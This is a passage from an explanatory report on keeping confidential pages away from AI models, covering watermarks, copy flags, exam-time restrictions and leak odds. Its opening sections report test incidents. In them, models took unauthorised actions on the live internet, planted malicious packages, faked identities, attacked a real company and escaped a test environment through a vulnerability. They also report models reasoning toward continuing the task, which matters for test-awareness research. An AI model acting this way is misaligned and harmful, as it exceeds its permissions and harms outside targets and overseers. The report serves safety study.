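Anthropic came to doubt that the confined models made these errors simply because they were fooled. In July it had blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also biased towards whatever let them continue the task. When investigators replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model mentioned that possibility in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Tools for examining the model's internal activity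 gave weak evidence that it sometimes registered the environment as real while writing that it was simulated, though Anthropic warns that these tools can produce false explanations.

In tests of Mythos 5, telling the model the truth about its situation was safer than leaving it to guess. When investigators added a line stating that the server was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

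### When models recognise a test

The opposite problem arises when a model correctly works out that it is being tested. Anthropic notes that models may behave better because they recognise an evaluation, which would make the results misleading. In its own reconstructions of the incidents, however, models behaved worse when they recognised the test.

The reconstructions used a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. One possible clue was that a language model had written the messages from supposed humans, and they read that way. So these figures cannot show how often the same models would take such actions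 against targets they believed were real.

A correct answer is not proof that a model can tell the difference, because it may call everything a simulation. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(says "simulated" when it is simulated) ÷ P(says "simulated" when it is real)

If a model classifies 75% of both simulated and real settings as simulated, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and its answer is no evidence of which setting it is in. If it classifies 75% of simulated settings but only 5% of real ones as simulated, the ratio is 15. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards the first pattern when they are uncertain, because so much of their training is simulated. Measuring the ratio would require matched real and simulated tasks, and real tasks on which a model might do damage are hard to run safely.

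### Failed isolation and failed ignorance

Isolation limits what a system can reach, and ignorance limits what it knows. Either can fail while the other holds:

| | The model misreads its situation | The model reads its situation correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation holds** | The outcome that designers of a simulated world want | Models in Anthropic's reconstructions recognised the simulation |
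| **Isolation fails** | Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation | Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but attacked it anyway |

The entry for Mythos 5 takes the model's written reasoning at face value. Opus 4.7 only partly belongs under correct reading. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and when investigators asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real. But in 75% it also said that it had permission to enter the system, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A stronger note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model misunderstood what it was permitted to do, and its operators had no reason to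 hide those limits from it.

Anthropic's four incidents began with failed isolation. None of the models had to persuade a keeper to open the connection, so the incidents are little evidence for or against Chalmers's claim about persuasion. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models caused the isolation failure themselves by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of a test environment. This took knowledge of computer security, which testers could hardly withhold from a system whose hacking ability they wanted to measure.

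According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing at the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had connected it on purpose, so the incident was not a failure of isolation.

The two failures also need different fixes. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. That would be true whatever the models thought about their surroundings. But even with a perfectly sealed network, the testers would not have learned how a model behaves when it believes its targets are real.

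## Which controls still work when inputs cannot be sealed?

A safeguard can be useful without keeping a page from every model. It can act on the recording device or at the company that runs the model, or it can help the owner find out afterwards who leaked the page. Limits on an agent's actions, like the rule that protected the bakery's payment, can also work without sealed inputs, as can caps on outgoing data. Neither stops a person from showing a secret to a model.

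### Marks that copiers recognise

In early 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn was experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that refused to copy banknotes. He traced the refusal to a pattern of five small circles repeated on the ten-euro note. Some copiers stop when they detect five circles in that arrangement.

Image-editing software looks for a different mark, a digital watermark that Currency News describes as a subtle change to the note's artwork. The detection system comes from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which says its members are 36 central banks and note printers. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that Adobe added the system to the image editor Photoshop CS in October 2003, after other software companies had used it, and that the central banks gave manufacturers the code for free. CBCDG's *Banknotes & Counterfeit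 Deterrence* says that manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily and that it cannot track what people do with their computers.

Several things made cooperation easy. A few central banks decide what every genuine note looks like, so they can put the mark on all of them. Few customers have a good reason to print realistic money, so manufacturers lose little by blocking it. The system also doesn't have to catch every copy. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as one layer of protection among several, and a shopkeeper can still check the paper. The same page reports that counterfeiting remains low overall, but with several layers in place, that doesn't show how much this one contributes.

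An ordinary phone will still photograph a banknote, but this hardly matters to a central bank because nobody can spend the photograph. Photographing a confidential page is enough to leak its contents, so a similar control for documents would have to work in every camera.

If phone makers agreed to build cameras that refused to photograph any page with a "confidential" mark, anyone could print the mark on a page they didn't want photographed, such as a landlord's unfair contract or evidence of fraud. The pattern of circles on banknotes has already spread in this way. In December 2025, people found it on settlement cheques they received after a data breach at an American health insurer. That was a sensible use, but it shows that the pattern does not prove a central bank printed the page.

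### Copy flags and the 2005 bill

Digital music recorders used a simpler mark called a copy flag, which indicates whether a machine may make a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* describes a 1992 US law that banned the sale of digital audio recorders without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. In this system, the music carries one bit showing whether the recording is under copyright and another showing whether the source is an original. A recorder can make any number of copies of a copyrighted original, but it marks each one as not original, which blocks other recorders from copying it.

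A hobby magazine published plans for a small circuit that changed the copyright bit as it passed between two machines. A larger gap was that the law did not cover personal computers. An American appeals court later ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was a computer accessory and not a digital audio recorder, so it didn't need the flag. A microphone in front of a loudspeaker doesn't pick up the flag, because its two bits are not part of the sound.

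Film studios wanted a broader rule for video. In December 2005 two members of Congress introduced the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005*, which covered devices that turn analog video signals into digital recordings. Each device would have to check for a copy flag called CGMS-A and a watermark called VEIL. If it found the watermark but no flag, it would have to treat the video as forbidden to copy, because the flag was presumed to have been removed. It could keep such video for at most 90 minutes. Someone who deliberately broke the rules for profit could face five years in prison for a first offence.

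The bill exempted professional equipment and any device already sold. It also applied only to signals in listed video formats, such as those on a cable between a player and a recorder. A camera pointed at a television receives light rather than one of these signals, so the bill apparently would not have covered filming a screen, which is the most important way to capture secrets shown on it.

The computer scientist Ed Felten tried to find out what the watermark rule in the Analog Hole Bill would require. The company behind the VEIL watermark wanted $10,000 and a promise not to discuss the specification, and would license only the half that detects the mark. Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006) argues that without those details, nobody could judge the bill's cost or how often it would block lawful copying. The bill never became law.

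Banknote marks are secret too, but manufacturers chose to use them and most customers never notice. The video bill would have imposed costs on every manufacturer of these recorders and restricted copying that many customers considered normal, mainly to benefit the film industry. A law to keep confidential pages away from AI would face the same opposition and would have to cover far more devices.

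### Recording lights on glasses

Meta's camera glasses have a small light that comes on when the wearer records, so people nearby can object or cover what they are working on. *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that some owners blocked the light and others paid to have it removed. In July 2026, Meta said it would disable the camera on glasses if someone had tampered with the light (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*).

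Owners could also start filming and then cover the light, because the glasses checked for a blocked light only when a recording began. *Meta is closing a loophole* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta began releasing a fix in August, its second privacy update in less than two months. The company expects to need more, according to *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026). Checking only once is an old mistake in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called for systems that check every access.

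A working recording light barely inconveniences an honest wearer, and it could expose a candidate using camera glasses in an exam hall. It would not have helped TSMC, because the employee who opened the file wanted the visitor to photograph it. Phones usually have no such light, and a maker that includes one can later decide not to. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was testing glasses that would keep the light off. Bans on camera glasses at least do not depend on the light, and *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) reports that they are spreading.

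### Switching off photo recognition for an exam

A company that runs a model can refuse a photograph no matter what device took it. Chinese companies do this during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 exam.

During exam hours of China's gaokao in June 2025, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused those of test papers, according to Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. Doubao would still identify a landscape, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Refusing only test papers is less inconvenient for users, but the software has to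 recognise a test paper, and a candidate might get past it by cropping the picture to a single diagram. Refusing all photographs prevents this but also blocks every other use of the feature.

The companies repeated the restrictions in 2026. At 8:30 on the first morning, two reporters outside an exam site in Shenzhen sent Doubao the same screenshot of a mock paper. The reporter with an iPhone got a message that the feature was closed for the exam, while the one with a Huawei phone got a message saying only that the picture broke the rules. After the exam began, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the screenshot, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (2026). This quick check used one easily recognised picture, so it shows that the restrictions were on but not how hard they were to evade.

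It is unclear whether the government ordered any of these restrictions. In late May, Baidu said it had received no instruction to restrict its services, and Doubao's customer service had not yet received official notice. The restrictions were still fairly consistent, which is easier to arrange when a few large companies run most of the popular apps and all want to stay on good terms with the authorities.

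Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) describes an argument on Chinese social media about whether the restrictions were necessary. Exam centres already ban phones and use signal jammers, so a cheat has to get past those before the app's refusal matters. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor quoted in Shan's *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (2026), replied that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in an exam. Nobody has published a count of the cheating that the restrictions prevented. The restrictions also inconvenienced younger pupils, whose homework apps stopped answering questions during exam hours, but only for a few hours on a few days.

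The same method would work badly for trade secrets. An exam has a timetable and a recognisable layout, while a company's design can reach a model on any day and look like any other technical drawing. The company could give each AI provider a digital fingerprint of the design to compare with incoming pictures, but it would have to trust dozens of providers, and the fingerprint would have to match tilted photographs and partial pages without blocking other companies' drawings.

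### Account checks and patterns of use

Providers can also check who their users are and monitor what they do over time. An account check links requests to a person through, for example, a payment card or an employer's login. Shanghai Jiao Tong University runs several models for its staff and students, including Qwen3.5-27B, which reads images. The university's *本地大模型API使用文档* explains that to connect a program to these models, a user must log in through the university's portal and fill in a form to get a key, which has an expiry date. If someone misuses a key, the university knows whose it is and can cancel it.

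Monitoring can find patterns that don't show in any single request. A photograph of one tax question looks like homework. If an account sends 160 such photographs during the national tax accountant exam, the provider has good reason to investigate. A cheat who spreads the questions over ten accounts sends only 16 from each, so the provider would also have to notice that the accounts share a device, a payment card or a network address.

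Looking for patterns of misuse works better against repeated misuse than against a single leak, because by the time a provider notices one confidential page, its computers have already received it. The provider also has to keep records of what people photograph, including medical letters and bank statements, and then protect those records. Strict account checks also take some privacy from people who use a model anonymously for good reasons, such as a patient asking about an embarrassing illness.

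### Models that nobody supervises

Someone with an open-weight model can avoid both the exam restrictions and the account checks. After they download the weights, the model runs on their own computer, and the developer doesn't see the photographs or have any way to switch the model off. The university's Qwen model is an example, because anyone can download the same weights and run them without a key. At 4 bits a weight, its 27 billion weights take up

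27 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 × 10⁹ bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes.

This fits in the memory of a good gaming computer. A developer can still train a model to refuse some requests before releasing it, but users can undo that with further training.

These controls matter less because open-weight models read pages about as well as the best closed ones. In the tests of photographed documents described earlier, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B scored within half a point of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, and the open-weight PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 beat both.

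The gap between open and closed models is larger when a model has to work something out from a picture. In *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026) tested 28 leading models at the University of Hong Kong and its partner institutions. They found that basic image recognition was mature across the industry, but strong and weak models differed in harder reasoning and aesthetic judgement. Their summary compares Chinese models with international ones, so it gives no exact figure for the gap between open and closed models.

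Provider controls hinder someone who needs the best available reasoning, such as a candidate facing a very difficult exam question, but do little against someone who only wants to transcribe and search stolen pages. A school pupil who has never installed a model is also much easier to stop than a company whose business is stealing designs. Han's equipment sent pictures to a laptop at home, and if the model ran on that laptop, no provider could have refused to process them.

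### Marks that identify the leaker

When the owner of a document can't stop someone from photographing it, they may still be able to find out who did. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page that encode the date, the time and the printer. Software can mark a screen in a similar way, by making small patches slightly lighter or darker in a different pattern for each viewer. If a photograph of the screen turns up later, the owner can decode the pattern and look up the viewer's name.

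A mark hidden in an image can survive being photographed. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2020) trained one neural network to hide 100 bits in a picture and another to read them back from a photograph of it. They tested the networks on 1,890 photographs, using three printers, three screens and three cameras, and the second network recovered 98.7% of the bits correctly on average. Some of the 100 bits are needed for error correction, which leaves at least 56 for the message. An employer needs only 16 bits to give each of 65,536 people a different number.

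The test pictures were mostly ordinary photographs, which have texture that can hide a pattern. A page of black text on white has much less, so the mark would probably have to be more visible to reach the same accuracy. A thief can also photograph a single paragraph and capture only part of the pattern.

An owner can instead mark each copy by varying its wording. Suppose a document has eight places where either of two phrasings would do, such as "about" or "roughly". That gives 2⁸ = 256 versions, enough for each member of a thirty-person team to get a different one. A photograph showing only three of those places would narrow the search to about one in eight members, or roughly four people.

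An AI model can remove both kinds of mark without the thief knowing they exist. Transcribing a page drops the shading behind the words, and rewriting the transcript removes the chosen phrasings. Only changes to the facts, like the altered training settings mentioned earlier, are likely to survive, and a wrong figure in an engineering document could be dangerous. Marks are therefore most useful when investigators find the original photographs on a phone or in cloud storage, and least useful when they have only a competitor's summary.

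A mark also identifies an account, which may not belong to the person with the camera. One of the TSMC employees opened files with an unsuspecting colleague's password. A mark on those pages would have identified the colleague, so an employer needs other evidence, such as door records, before accusing anyone.

The prospect of being identified can still prevent a leak. An engineer with a career to lose may reconsider after reading about the prison sentences in the TSMC case. Deterrence has much less effect on a spy whose government will bring them home, and none on someone who uploads a file by mistake.

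### One design document

Suppose thirty engineers at a company that makes insulin pumps work from a 12-page design for a new valve. The company plans to apply for a patent in nine months, and until then it wants to keep the design out of any AI model it doesn't control.

| Path to a model | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer uploads the file to a public chatbot | Software blocks the upload, and the company provides an approved model on its own computers | The engineer retypes a paragraph on a personal phone |
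| A program on the laptop captures the screen | The document viewer blocks screenshots | A separate camera photographs the screen |
| The company's AI assistant quotes the design to other staff | The assistant can search only files that its user may open | Someone saves a copy in a shared folder |
| A supplier uploads its copy | Each supplier gets only the drawings for its own part, under a contract that bans outside AI tools | The supplier's staff ignore the contract |
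| A transcription app records a design meeting | The team meets in person and leaves phones outside | Someone repeats the discussion on a video call |
| An engineer photographs the design at work | Engineers open the file only in a room without phones or wearables | A guard misses a pair of camera glasses |
| An engineer photographs it at home | The company blocks remote access to the file | A manager makes an exception for an urgent repair |
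| An engineer describes the valve from memory | Each engineer sees only the part they need | No technical control can stop them |

Most companies could adopt the first four controls without much trouble. These controls deal with the most likely accidents, but any of the thirty engineers can still get around them with a phone. The controlled room and the block on remote access address that, but they would inconvenience engineers as they would have at TSMC.

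The company can reduce several risks at once by showing the full design to fewer people. If only eight engineers need all 12 pages, the other 22 cannot photograph or remember the parts they never saw. Per-viewer marks somewhat deter those eight from leaking it. An insider could still take the design out by hiding a camera or remembering how the valve works. The table has no row for controls at outside AI providers because that person could use an open-weight model.

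### Buying time

The company needs to keep the secret for only nine months. If p is the chance of a leak in any one year and stays constant, the chance of at least one leak within t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

Suppose, for illustration, that the controls reduce the annual chance of a leak from 10% to 2%. Over nine months, the chance of a leak falls from about 7.6% to 1.5%. For a secret that has to last thirty years, it falls from about 96% to 45%.

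Imperfect controls can still be worthwhile for things that soon stop being secret, like exam questions and unfiled patents. They also deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy, and leave guards and investigators with fewer cases to look into. The controls can save a company more money than they cost even if they don't stop every leak.

The argument is much weaker when one leak would do permanent and very serious harm. If a laboratory worked out how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, a 1.5% chance of the method leaking within nine months might already be too high, and the risk would continue after that. Catching the leaker would not make the method secret again. Since nobody can leak a method that has not been worked out, the laboratory would do better to decide before the experiment whether anyone should produce that knowledge.
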